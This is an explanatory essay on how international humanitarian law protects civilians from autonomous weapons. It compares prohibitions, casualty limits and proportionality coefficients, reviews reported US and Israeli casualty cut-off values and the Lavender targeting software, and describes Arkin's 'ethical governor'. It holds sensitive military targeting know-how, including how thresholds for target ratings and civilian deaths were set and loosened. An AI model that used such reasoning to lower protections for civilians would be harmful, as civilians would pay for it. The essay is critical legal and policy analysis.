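# Fixed and adjustable protections for civilians in autonomous weapons

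## What the law fixes for civilians and what it leaves to judgment

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, protects civilians in two ways. Some protections are absolute. For example, nobody may aim an attack at a civilian, however much an army would gain by it. Other protections depend on circumstances. An attack on a legitimate military target may kill civilians nearby and still be lawful, provided the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. A pilot can sometimes make that comparison just before firing, and hold fire if something has changed. An autonomous weapon attacks with no person involved after activation, so any protection it gives civilians has to come from its design or from settings that somebody chose beforehand. But the military gain from destroying a target can shrink within hours, and the number of civilians nearby can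 change even faster.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use versions of this definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but think it is too broad for most purposes because it includes missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. The breadth is useful here because a mine and an AI-guided drone raise the same question of what somebody fixed in advance.

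A group of government experts has debated these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and, according to a UN transcript, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, resembles the American one but adds that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Under an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon was already considered autonomous even if a person had told it what to look for. The chair explained, according to another UN transcript, that a system still counts as autonomous if people set a class of targets and the system works out which objects within that class to attack. The chair contrasted this with a specific group of targets determined by the people planning the attack, such as a particular enemy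 formation.

So every autonomous attack follows from a human decision, but that decision may be early and general. Often it is the choice of a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon is set to treat as a target. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, so for now the general rules apply. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

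### Status, weight and threshold

A "protected-status value" in a weapon's software could mean three things. It could mean protected status itself, which is a yes-or-no matter of whether the law forbids targeting a person or object. It could mean a weight, a number for how much a given harm or military gain counts when someone compares the two. Or it could mean the threshold at which the harm becomes "excessive" and the attack unlawful.

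A designer who protects a hospital by giving it a very large weight treats a fixed protection as an adjustable one, because a large enough gain would still justify bombing the hospital under that system. The law does not allow this trade. Military advantage, the concrete and direct military gain that an attacker expects from an attack, never justifies aiming an attack at a civilian. It affects only how much incidental harm the law tolerates, meaning the death, injury or damage that civilians and civilian objects suffer from an attack aimed at something else.

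In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a Chatham House study, Gillard (2018) insists that judges should ask whether an attack had a military target before they ask whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. She criticises judges who lost sight of this order. In one case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, shells had hit a football match in a car park, with some soldiers among a crowd of about 200. The trial judges held that the expected civilian harm was excessive, though they had also found no clear sign that the attackers knew soldiers were there. In Gillard's view that finding should have decided the case, because an attack with no military target is unlawful however much civilian harm is expected.

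### Distinction and doubt

The main text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including Israel, are not parties to it. Gillard nonetheless treats its wording on incidental harm as a fair statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the principle, Article 51(2) applies it to civilians, and Article 52(1) applies it to their property. An army may not attack civilians in reprisal for what the enemy has done (Article 51(6)), and the enemy's violations, such as hiding behind civilians, do not release the attacker from its duties (Article 51(8)).

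Under Article 52(2), an object is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object's status therefore depends partly on military advantage, and a bridge may stop being a lawful target when the front moves away from it. But an object that contributes nothing to military action may not be attacked, whatever an attacker would gain from destroying it.

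Under Article 50(1), an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) similarly requires an attacker in doubt to presume that houses, schools, places of worship and other places normally given over to civilian purposes are not being used for military action. Neither article puts a figure on "doubt", so whoever sets the confidence level at which a weapon's image classifier accepts an object as a tank is supplying one.

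A few protections cover even some military objectives. Article 56 forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A dam loses this protection only if the enemy uses it for something other than its normal function, in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and if attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support.

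### When status changes

A person's status can change, as other circumstances do, which makes weapons harder to design. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who fires a mortar in the morning and goes back to the fields may well be protected again by the afternoon, though lawyers disagree about exactly when such participation ends.

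Soldiers, conversely, can gain protection from attack. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or who cannot fight because they are wounded or unconscious, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 42 protects aircrew parachuting from an aircraft in distress while they are in the air. Once they land, they must get a chance to surrender, unless they are evidently engaging in a hostile act.

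A building's status changes with its use. A school that houses an enemy command post can become a military objective and can cease to be one when the officers leave. Article 13 gives hospitals more protection. A civilian medical unit loses its protection only if somebody uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian function. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning is ignored. Under the same article, harmful acts do not include staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves or their patients, sentries at the door, rifles taken from the wounded, or soldiers present for medical reasons.

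That list makes automatic recognition difficult, because a camera that detects armed men at a hospital entrance has detected something the law expressly allows. Loss of protection also depends on a sequence of events, with a misuse, a warning, a wait and a refusal, which no single sensor reading can establish. If a weapon's settings cause it to miss a hospital's loss of protection, the army forgoes an attack, but if they cause it to miss a surrender, it kills someone whom nobody may lawfully target.

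### What goes on each side of the comparison

An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the incidental harm an attacker may expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Proportionality depends on what the attacker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, so the number of people who actually died does not determine whether the attack was proportionate.

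Military advantage is the side of the comparison that varies most. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports a 2016 discussion among about 20 military, government and academic experts, convened by the ICRC and Université Laval. Several held that "a life is a life", meaning that all civilian lives weigh the same in every conflict. One participant proposed giving medical staff more weight, but this met scepticism. The experts agreed, however, that destroying an identical tank can bring a different advantage in a different setting, and that the number of civilian deaths the law would tolerate can therefore differ too.

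Assessing that gain requires information beyond the target itself. The gain must be military, so political benefits and damage to civilian morale do not count, and it must be more than speculative. States also insist on judging the advantage of an attack as a whole. Gillard gives the example of an anti-aircraft site whose destruction may be worth little unless other strikes also remove the neighbouring sites. In that case, both advantage and harm should be assessed across the whole set of strikes. A weapon approaching one site cannot sense whether the other strikes are still going ahead.

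The harm an attacker must count includes more than damage from the blast. The treaty requires military advantage to be "direct" but puts no such condition on harm. Gillard argues that if a strike on a power station would foreseeably stop water purification and so spread disease, the attacker must count the disease. Unlike people, objects do not all count equally. The experts in Gisel's report would give a school more weight than a shop, and Gillard adds that damage to a water plant weighs more when earlier attacks have damaged others. A weight set for water plants at the start of a campaign can therefore be too low a month later.

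### Why "excessive" has no agreed number

Neither the Protocol nor the military manuals define how much harm is excessive. The ICRC's draft used "proportionate", but some states objected. According to one expert in Gisel's report, the conference then substituted "excessive" without much discussion. The Statute of the International Criminal Court requires harm to be "clearly excessive" before an attack is a war crime. Gillard and the Dutch military lawyer van den Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, both stress that this higher threshold is for prosecuting individuals, and that armies must meet the Protocol's stricter standard of avoiding "excessive" harm.

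The extremes are easy enough. Gillard takes two examples from military manuals: bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, and striking an ammunition depot beside one farmer ploughing a field would not. Between them there is very little to go on. In 2010 the German federal prosecutor considered a NATO airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen in Afghanistan, and concluded that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal found it excessive to fire twelve shells at the apartment of the Serb leader Milan Martić in a residential area. The appeal judges faulted their analysis, and so the case fixed nothing. When the experts in Gisel's report discussed a strike that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, one of them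 saw no straight answer, and most of the others thought the law could live with that. (Experiments that put the same scenarios to many people also find wide disagreement.)

Van den Boogaard has made one of the more serious attempts to give commanders a firmer standard. He proposes grading both military advantage and civilian damage on a five-step scale (marginal, minor, medium, major and massive) and comparing them in a grid. Attacks on one side of the grid's diagonal are permitted. Around the diagonal, he expects a zone in which reasonable commanders may differ, and a commander who stays within it does not break the law.

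A single fixed ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage would be wrong for both very small and very large advantages. Van den Boogaard argues that a marginal advantage will probably fail the "concrete and direct" requirement, so that the attack must not go ahead if even limited civilian damage is likely. Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombarding a whole town as if the separate military objectives in it were one, however large the gain.

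Van den Boogaard and Gillard disagree about how to account for probability. Gillard would give a harm or an advantage less weight the less likely it is. Van den Boogaard wants the chance of success to be a third factor alongside harm and advantage, and cites the 2003 American strikes aimed at Saddam Hussein, which relied on very unreliable information and killed many civilians. Anyone writing a formula to weigh harm against advantage has to choose between multiplying each by its probability and adding the chance of success as a separate input.

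Van den Boogaard and Gillard both reject the idea that a formula could settle the question. Van den Boogaard says the circumstances of each attack matter too much for a single formula to fit every case, and he wants his own scale to guide commanders without authorising anything. Gillard considers "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard, and applying it remains a value judgment that a commander must make reasonably and in good faith. Armed forces do use grids and scores. Some experts in Gisel's report confirmed that such tools have existed for many years, a few with figures on both sides, and many experts found that they helped support a commander's decision.

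The law sets no numerical threshold for civilian harm, so it seems that a number programmed into a weapon cannot be the legal limit. It can be a policy limit, set low enough to avoid the range where the lawfulness of an attack is disputed. States already adopt such policies. In its Libya campaign, NATO's limit was zero expected civilian casualties. A policy stricter than the law prevents an army from carrying out some lawful attacks. A looser one gives the army no legal protection because, as Gillard points out, approval from a higher level of command cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

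### Precautions and the duty to stop

Even when the harm to civilians would not be "excessive", Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid incidental harm or at least minimize it. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, paragraph 3 requires them to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. An attack that would kill two civilians for a large military gain may therefore still be unlawful if waiting an hour would have spared both without any military disadvantage.

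Article 57(2)(b) matters most for a weapon already on its way. The attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it enjoys special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. Gillard reads this duty as binding everyone in a position to notice, including the person merely carrying out the attack, for as long as anyone can still call it off. New facts trigger the duty, so a pilot need not second-guess the planners on the same facts. "Apparent" is a high bar, but crew members who learn something relevant but inconclusive should report it to those coordinating the operation. Gillard admits that the people carrying out an attack often see the civilians but don't know how much military advantage the attack is expected to bring.

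When a weapon has no crew, it is unclear to whom anything would become apparent. A state could keep a person watching with a link to recall the weapon, equip the weapon to detect certain changes, or confine it to a short time and a small area in which little is likely to change. Britain has declared that the duty to cancel covers only those with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so, so one could argue that launching a weapon nobody can recall ends the duty at launch. That reading would reward a state for removing the means of stopping an attack. The duties to take constant care and to choose suitable weapons apply before launch and weigh against this reading, as does the separate obligation in Article 36 to review new weapons for legality.

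### Three ways to encode a protection

A designer has three basic tools. A prohibition is a software condition that blocks an attack whatever the military advantage. A casualty limit stops an attack, or sends it to a higher authority for approval, when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. The third tool assigns weights to harms and advantages, totals each, and blocks the attack when the ratio of harm to advantage exceeds a set maximum, called the proportionality coefficient.

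An example with invented numbers illustrates how fixed and adjustable protections differ. An enemy air-defence vehicle stands beside a block of flats. Planners score the advantage of destroying it at 8 out of 10 and expect two civilian deaths. They launch an autonomous weapon, and then one of three things happens. In Change A, the vehicle fires off its missiles, and the advantage falls to 2. In Change B, families return to the flats, and expected deaths rise to 12. In Change C, the crew surrenders. Suppose the weapon's software contains one of three rules: a prohibition on attacking people who have surrendered, a casualty limit of five, or a coefficient that allows 0.5 expected civilian deaths per point of advantage.

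| Situation | Advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Prohibition | Casualty limit of 5 | Coefficient of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 8 | 2 | Allows | Allows | Allows (0.25) |
| A: missiles spent | 2 | 2 | Allows | Allows | Blocks (1.0) |
| B: families return | 8 | 12 | Allows | Blocks | Blocks (1.5) |
| C: crew surrenders | 8 | 2 | Blocks | Allows | Allows (0.25) |

All of this assumes that the new facts reach the weapon. If they don't, every row gives the same answer as the first.

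Change C alters the crew's status and affects only the prohibition. Attacking the crew is now unlawful, but their vehicle may still be a lawful target once they are clear of it. Surrendered crew standing next to it are still not civilians, and the Protocol's wording on incidental harm mentions only civilians. Gillard notes that some lawyers think the customary rule covers every protected person. Software that counted only civilian deaths would leave out any deaths among the surrendered crew.

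Change B alters the harm, and it is uncertain how the law applies. One scholar whom van den Boogaard quotes has suggested treating two to four expected civilian casualties as moderate and five or more as substantial. Twelve deaths are well into the substantial range, but the advantage of removing an air-defence system is also substantial, and commanders might reasonably disagree. The limit blocks the attack because someone set it at five. The law more clearly requires the attacker to ask whether the strike could wait or use a smaller warhead.

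Change A leaves the civilians where they were, so the prohibition and the casualty limit give the same result as before. But on van den Boogaard's argument, an advantage that has become marginal no longer justifies even two deaths. Change A is also the hardest change to detect, because an empty launcher can look much like a full one from the air. The score may rise again if a supply truck is twenty minutes away.

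## Casualty limits set by human commanders in the United States and Israel

Armies used casualty limits long before anyone proposed programming one into a weapon. American commanders worked under a numerical limit for much of the period after 11 September 2001, and Israeli officers reportedly received one on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack. People approved each strike, so the weapons were not autonomous. But the two cases show how an adjustable limit changes during a war, who changes it, and whether people keep weighing civilian harm against military advantage once a limit is set.

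### The American no-strike list

The firmest protections in the United States are in a no-strike list, which names places that American forces may not attack unless someone with authority changes their recorded status. The most detailed public rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified version. The 2015 version sorts protected facilities into two categories. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps, embassies and dams that would flood civilian areas if they broke. The other includes houses, markets, stadiums, food stores and most civilian utilities.

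Only the president or the defense secretary can change the categories. Normally, only the combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of American forces in a region, or the commander's designated representative can change a single entry. If an enemy unit moves into a school, the command must add a second, "hostile" code to the school's database record, move the school from the no-strike list to the target list, and record the time and the reason. The original code stays in the record. Analysts should then review the intelligence from time to time. If the building shows no sign of returning to its old use after 12 months, the command should ask for the protected entry to be removed from the database.

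Forces may attack a listed place without first changing the list if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using it and the strike can't wait, or if troops are taking fire from it. A group of writers with operational experience, in Just Security, an online forum on security law, describe the circumstances for overriding the list as exceptional and very narrow. The 2015 wording seems looser, since many targets are urgent in a fast-moving war.

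The list can also be out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a check against the latest version before an attack, and warn that distributing changes slowly puts civilians at risk. Images of the target area should be no more than 90 days old, although a commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. If an autonomous weapon carries its own copy of the list, that copy could also be out of date, and nobody would be on board to make a last check.

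The list also mixes legal protections with political ones. Some places are on it because the law forbids attacking them, others because attacking them would anger an ally or cause some other trouble. The instruction allows planners to leave even the most sensitive places off the list, depending partly on whether military advantage "outweighs" the legal and policy concerns. That test is reasonable for a place protected only by policy, but wrong for a working hospital. Anyone who copied the list into a weapon's software would need to know why each entry was there.

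### Estimating how many civilians an attack will harm

Planners estimate the harm that striking a lawful target would do to everything around it. The Pentagon calls this collateral damage estimation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff organise it around five questions. Have forces positively identified the target? Are protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? How many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? Is that harm excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

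Estimating casualties comes fourth because the main purpose is to avoid harming civilians. According to an article in Just Security, analysts estimate casualties only if civilians are still at risk after the available ways of sparing them have been tried. Commanders then use the estimate to help judge whether the attack would be disproportionate and to determine who may approve it.

The 2015 instruction warns that estimates are "perishable" and that neither analysts nor commanders should treat them as an exact science. It requires that the commander be told about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures meant to reduce the harm. But it also states that the method should not be the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target.

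The estimate of civilian casualties depends on who counts as a civilian. American policy treats voluntary human shields as participants in the fighting, and analysts leave them out of the estimate. Analysts do count people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, and people whose reasons are unknown. Ten people on a roof could therefore add ten to the estimate or nothing, depending on a judgment about their motives.

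### The cut-off value

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV, was the number of expected civilian casualties above which the officer in charge of a strike had to ask someone more senior for approval. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two civilian deaths might require the approval of a one-star general. Larger estimates could go to the defense secretary or the president. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former senior military lawyer said the value determined who could approve an attack, rather than whether it could go ahead.

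So the value was a policy limit, not a legal one. The president and the defense secretary set it in the rules of engagement for each operation. If they gave no guidance, the combatant commander could set it.

Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel, told Defense Daily, a trade publication, where the number came from. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American campaign in Afghanistan, an armed drone's camera showed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car with four people around him. Gersten, who ran the drone cell, believed they were bodyguards. A military lawyer watching the same video in Florida said nobody could prove that they weren't civilians. The general in command held fire, and Omar got away. Some months later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten said it was partly meant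 to give commanders something they could use to make the lawyers stand down.

This is one officer's recollection, and Gersten plainly resented the lawyers. If it is right, the cut-off value began as a way to get strikes approved.

The known values varied a great deal:

| War and period | Value | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, after the 2003 invasion | 30 | Documents from WikiLeaks, cited by BuzzFeed News |
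| Iraq, about 2010 | 6 | Reports cited by BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, March 2015, against Islamic State (ISIS) | 0 | Declassified Pentagon report on the Hatra strike |
| Iraq, by early 2016 | 5 | Press reports cited by BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, single strikes in 2015–16 | 14 or 15, on request | Gersten, in Defense Daily |

The evidence is strongest for the Hatra figure, because the Pentagon released the document. The value of five is less certain, because Gersten recalled that the limit for most targets stayed at zero until the end of 2016. Both accounts could be true, since BuzzFeed News found that special forces, American aircraft and the wider coalition could all work under different values in the same theatre. An intelligence official also told the reporter about a drone team in which a soldier had said they were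 fine to shoot as long as the number was under ten, but that story is second-hand and anonymous, and the number matches no official value.

The value also depended on the target. Gersten gave it as 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Rank was therefore a proxy for military advantage, and the value for each rank was set before anyone knew what a particular commander was doing on a given day.

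In March 2015, American aircraft attacked an ISIS checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq, and probably killed four civilians, including a child. The Pentagon's report gave the civilian casualty limit as zero ("NCV = 0") and found that the strike had violated it. Even a limit of zero can't protect people whom nobody has noticed, because it applies to the number of civilians planners expect to harm.

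Having to ask a superior did not always delay a strike. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, in the middle of the night to request authority for a casualty limit of 15. Austin told him to do what he thought best, "100 times out of 100" in Gersten's words. Gersten added that when there was time for a discussion, it could take hours, so the limit seems to have restrained mainly strikes that were not urgent.

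### Why the Pentagon dropped the value

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily, without elaborating, that the department had found such values neither effective nor useful.

Outside critics complained that nobody knew whether the casualty estimates were accurate. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, said the military never compared the deaths it had predicted with the deaths that occurred. Investigators had visited strike sites in Afghanistan until 2015. When Garlasco worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, the population data came from old censuses. He pointed out that estimates could be too high or too low, so the military might be holding back from some strikes for no reason while underestimating the harm from others.

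The Pentagon replied that so many things affect civilian casualties that it was generally impractical to measure how well a single tool worked. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and noted that predicted and actual harm differed. Lewis has the stronger argument, because analysts can compare a few hundred predictions with a few hundred outcomes even though many causes contribute to any one death.

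A strike in Mosul shows how much these limits depend on the estimate of civilian casualties. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. More than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon said this was because the bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike didn't know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Any of the values in the table would have sent the decision to someone more senior if the estimate had been correct, but the actual estimate was too low to exceed any of them.

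Although the term was removed, authority to approve a strike still depends on tolerance levels for civilian casualties set in each operation's rules of engagement, according to an article in Just Security. The United States has also used limits that work more like a ban. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones would kill or injure no civilians, whatever the military gain.

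Austin, by then defense secretary, approved a broader Pentagon action plan on civilian harm in August 2022. It put specialists into the military commands, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and called for better data and investigations, roughly what Garlasco and Lewis had wanted. A permanent instruction followed in December 2023. In 2025, under Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the offices doing this work. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab came after this dismantling had begun.

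### Israel's limits after 7 October 2023

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's limits comes from two investigations. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based chiefly on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The New York Times published *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that December, after its reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

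According to Abraham's sources, the army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long check of each one. After 7 October, it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank, could be bombed at home. Two of the officers said that during the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, having previously allowed none when assassinating low-ranking militants. On several occasions it approved more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander. Dawn's summary of the investigation quotes one officer on a strike on 2 December 2023 aimed at the commander of the Shuja'iya battalion. The officer said those involved knew they would kill over 100 civilians.

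One of Abraham's sources remembered that the limit for junior operatives dropped from 15 to five after about a week. This made attacks difficult, because a whole family at home was enough to block a strike, and the army raised the limit again.

According to documents in The New York Times investigation, an order issued on 7 October gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers could often strike only if they expected no civilian harm, and they could rarely risk ten or more civilians. From November 2023 the military tightened some of the rules and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. The limit of 20 is much better supported than the brief drop to five, which rests on one anonymous source's memory.

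### Lavender and the number of targets

A casualty limit matters more when there are more targets, and software increased their number. According to Abraham, a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The army trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for people with similar characteristics, such as patterns of communication. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

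Lavender affected which people the casualty limit applied to, but it did not set the limit or launch any weapons. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers act on Lavender's ratings without looking at the underlying intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

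The army could also adjust the rating at which a person became a target. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold added police officers and civil defence workers as targets. Someone who worked with the team that built the system said its training data had also included some civil defence workers. Each of these choices changed who lost protection from attack, although the law treats that as a question of fact about each person.

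The sources also described the civilian estimates as unreliable. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that appeared to have left. If that share was half, the software counted five people in a house with ten residents. Under a limit of five, a strike on the house could go ahead even if all ten had stayed. On several occasions, strikes hit houses when the target wasn't there, because nobody had checked just beforehand.

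### The Israeli military's reply

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) gives the military's answer in full. The military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said that analysts must independently verify each target, and that its procedures require them to assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, not by category. It also said that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive, and rejected any suggestion of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

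The statement contains no figure for civilian deaths per target. Responding to the later investigation, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had followed the law.

Much of the disagreement is between accounts of what the directives require and accounts of what officers did, and both could be accurate. The military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, but here there is firmer evidence than testimony. Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that rates people by their similarity to known militants. The speaker said that his unit ranked the results and chose the threshold, and that people took the final decisions. The recording is hard to reconcile with the denial, but it doesn't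 show whether analysts skipped their checks in late 2023. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, rightly notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

### A limit on each strike does not limit the total

When a casualty limit applies to each strike, the maximum total harm it permits is the limit multiplied by the number of strikes. An army that strikes 50 targets once each, with a limit of 20 expected civilian deaths per strike, can expect up to 1,000 civilian deaths without anyone exceeding the limit. If the army lowers the limit to five but new software lengthens the target list to 37,000 people, the permitted total rises to 185,000.

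With a limit of 20 and the same list, the total would be 740,000, or about a third of Gaza's population of 2.3 million. These totals are ceilings, not estimates of deaths. The army did not necessarily strike everyone Lavender marked, and many strikes would have endangered fewer people than the limit allowed. But a ceiling that high does not restrict the campaign as a whole, even if every officer keeps to the limit on each strike.

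If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, as the army's own check suggested, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked were not members of Hamas's military wing. Any of them who were killed would not count towards a casualty limit, because the software had recorded them as targets.

According to The New York Times, an Israeli order of 8 October limited the number of civilians that strikes across Gaza could endanger to 500 a day, and the military withdrew it two days later. A daily limit is crude, since less important strikes in the morning could use it up and block an attack on a rocket crew that evening. But it still restricts the total number of civilians endangered when the number of targets grows, which a limit on each strike cannot do. The legal rule of proportionality cannot do this either, because it applies to one attack at a time.

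### Whether the numbers replace judgment

The most developed criticism of casualty limits is *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note by a specialist in the law of armed conflict at Utrecht University. Dorsey argues that proportionality calls for a commander to consider each attack in its context, and that this judgment is supposed to be difficult. With a fixed cut-off, the commander can approve a strike without further steps once the casualty estimate falls below it, and so compares two numbers instead of judging whether the harm is excessive.

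Dorsey expects AI tools to make this worse, because they produce more estimates, faster, and present them as optimised results. One mechanism she describes is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. Suppose an analyst estimates three deaths against a limit of five, and then a minibus stops outside the building. A commander anchored on three may raise the estimate to four and approve the strike, when a fresh count would have given twelve. She also worries that commanders will trust a machine's output too much, which is called automation bias, and gradually lose the ability to make these assessments because they so seldom have to.

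Dorsey's argument is about risk, and she doesn't compare commanders who had a cut-off value with commanders who didn't. Her account of the value also goes further than the American rules did. Under the 2015 instruction, commanders had to consider proportionality whatever the estimate, and the value determined only who made the decision. She describes how the number might influence a tired officer with a long list of targets. The drone team that was happy with anything under ten fits that description. So does the account of an Israeli source she quotes, who said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission even if the strike killed 20 civilians.

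Gersten makes a similar complaint, but his remedy would be to trust the commander. He thinks that setting a number was an attempt to quantify a moral decision, and that it took the decision away from commanders, whose whole training prepares them to make it. David Deptula, a retired air force general, objected specifically to the limit of zero, telling Defense Daily that it was far stricter than the law and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Enemies can also exploit a limit they know about. A former official told BuzzFeed News that once a president has announced a policy of no civilian casualties, militants will never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back.

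People who work to protect civilians were more inclined to defend the limit. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that it forced the military to discuss, before a campaign, how many civilian deaths it would accept. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought that pilots and staff far from the ground needed some kind of check. He said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians, and that a limit of one or five sent a clear message down the chain of command. The link to better outcomes is plausible, but he gave no figures, and commanders may have chosen low values for campaigns that were already less intense.

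The other benefit is consistency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted commanders at every level to use the same method so that similar attacks would get similar scrutiny. A single casualty limit can provide some of that consistency, but less when forces in the same country have different limits.

How much a casualty limit restrains officers depends largely on whether they must still justify each strike that falls within it. If they must, the limit adds a safeguard for civilians. If not, it works as a standing permission to kill up to that many people in a strike, and lowering it only reduces the number they may kill. The Israeli military says its directives require a separate justification for every target, but the officers who spoke to Abraham described a standing permission.

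## The ethical governor, with its prohibitions and table of permitted harm

The American and Israeli limits applied to officers, and a superior could overrule an officer or demand reasons. In 2009 three roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, designed software to impose similar limits on an autonomous weapon. Their "ethical governor" was the first worked design to combine fixed protections with an adjustable one. It had prohibitions that applied regardless of the military gain, and a table that permitted more harm for more important targets. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that Arkin's group generally gets the credit for the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

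The governor ran only in simulation, and its figures for weapon effects and permitted harm were hypothetical. It illustrates how such a design would work, but it can't be used to estimate how many civilians would be safer.

### The order of checks

The ethical governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the software as an add-on between a robot's control system and its weapons. When the control system proposes an attack, the governor allows, alters or suppresses it. In the tests, the control system proposed attacking every enemy it recognised, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

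The checks run in a fixed order each time the control system proposes an action. First, the weapon must have recognised its target with at least the level of certainty that planners set before the mission. If its certainty is too low, it may manoeuvre for a better look, but it may not fire.

The governor next checks the prohibitions, each of which is a logical condition that blocks the attack if it is true. The condition protecting cultural property, for instance, is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. If a known target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a noncombatant and alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner.

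Even if an attack violates no prohibition, the governor permits it only when the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force in a particular mission) require it. In the prototype, one such obligation was to engage enemy convoys. If no obligation applies, the weapon holds fire even against a lawful target. The law does not demand this extra requirement, but the requirement means that somebody has accepted responsibility for a specific order behind every attack.

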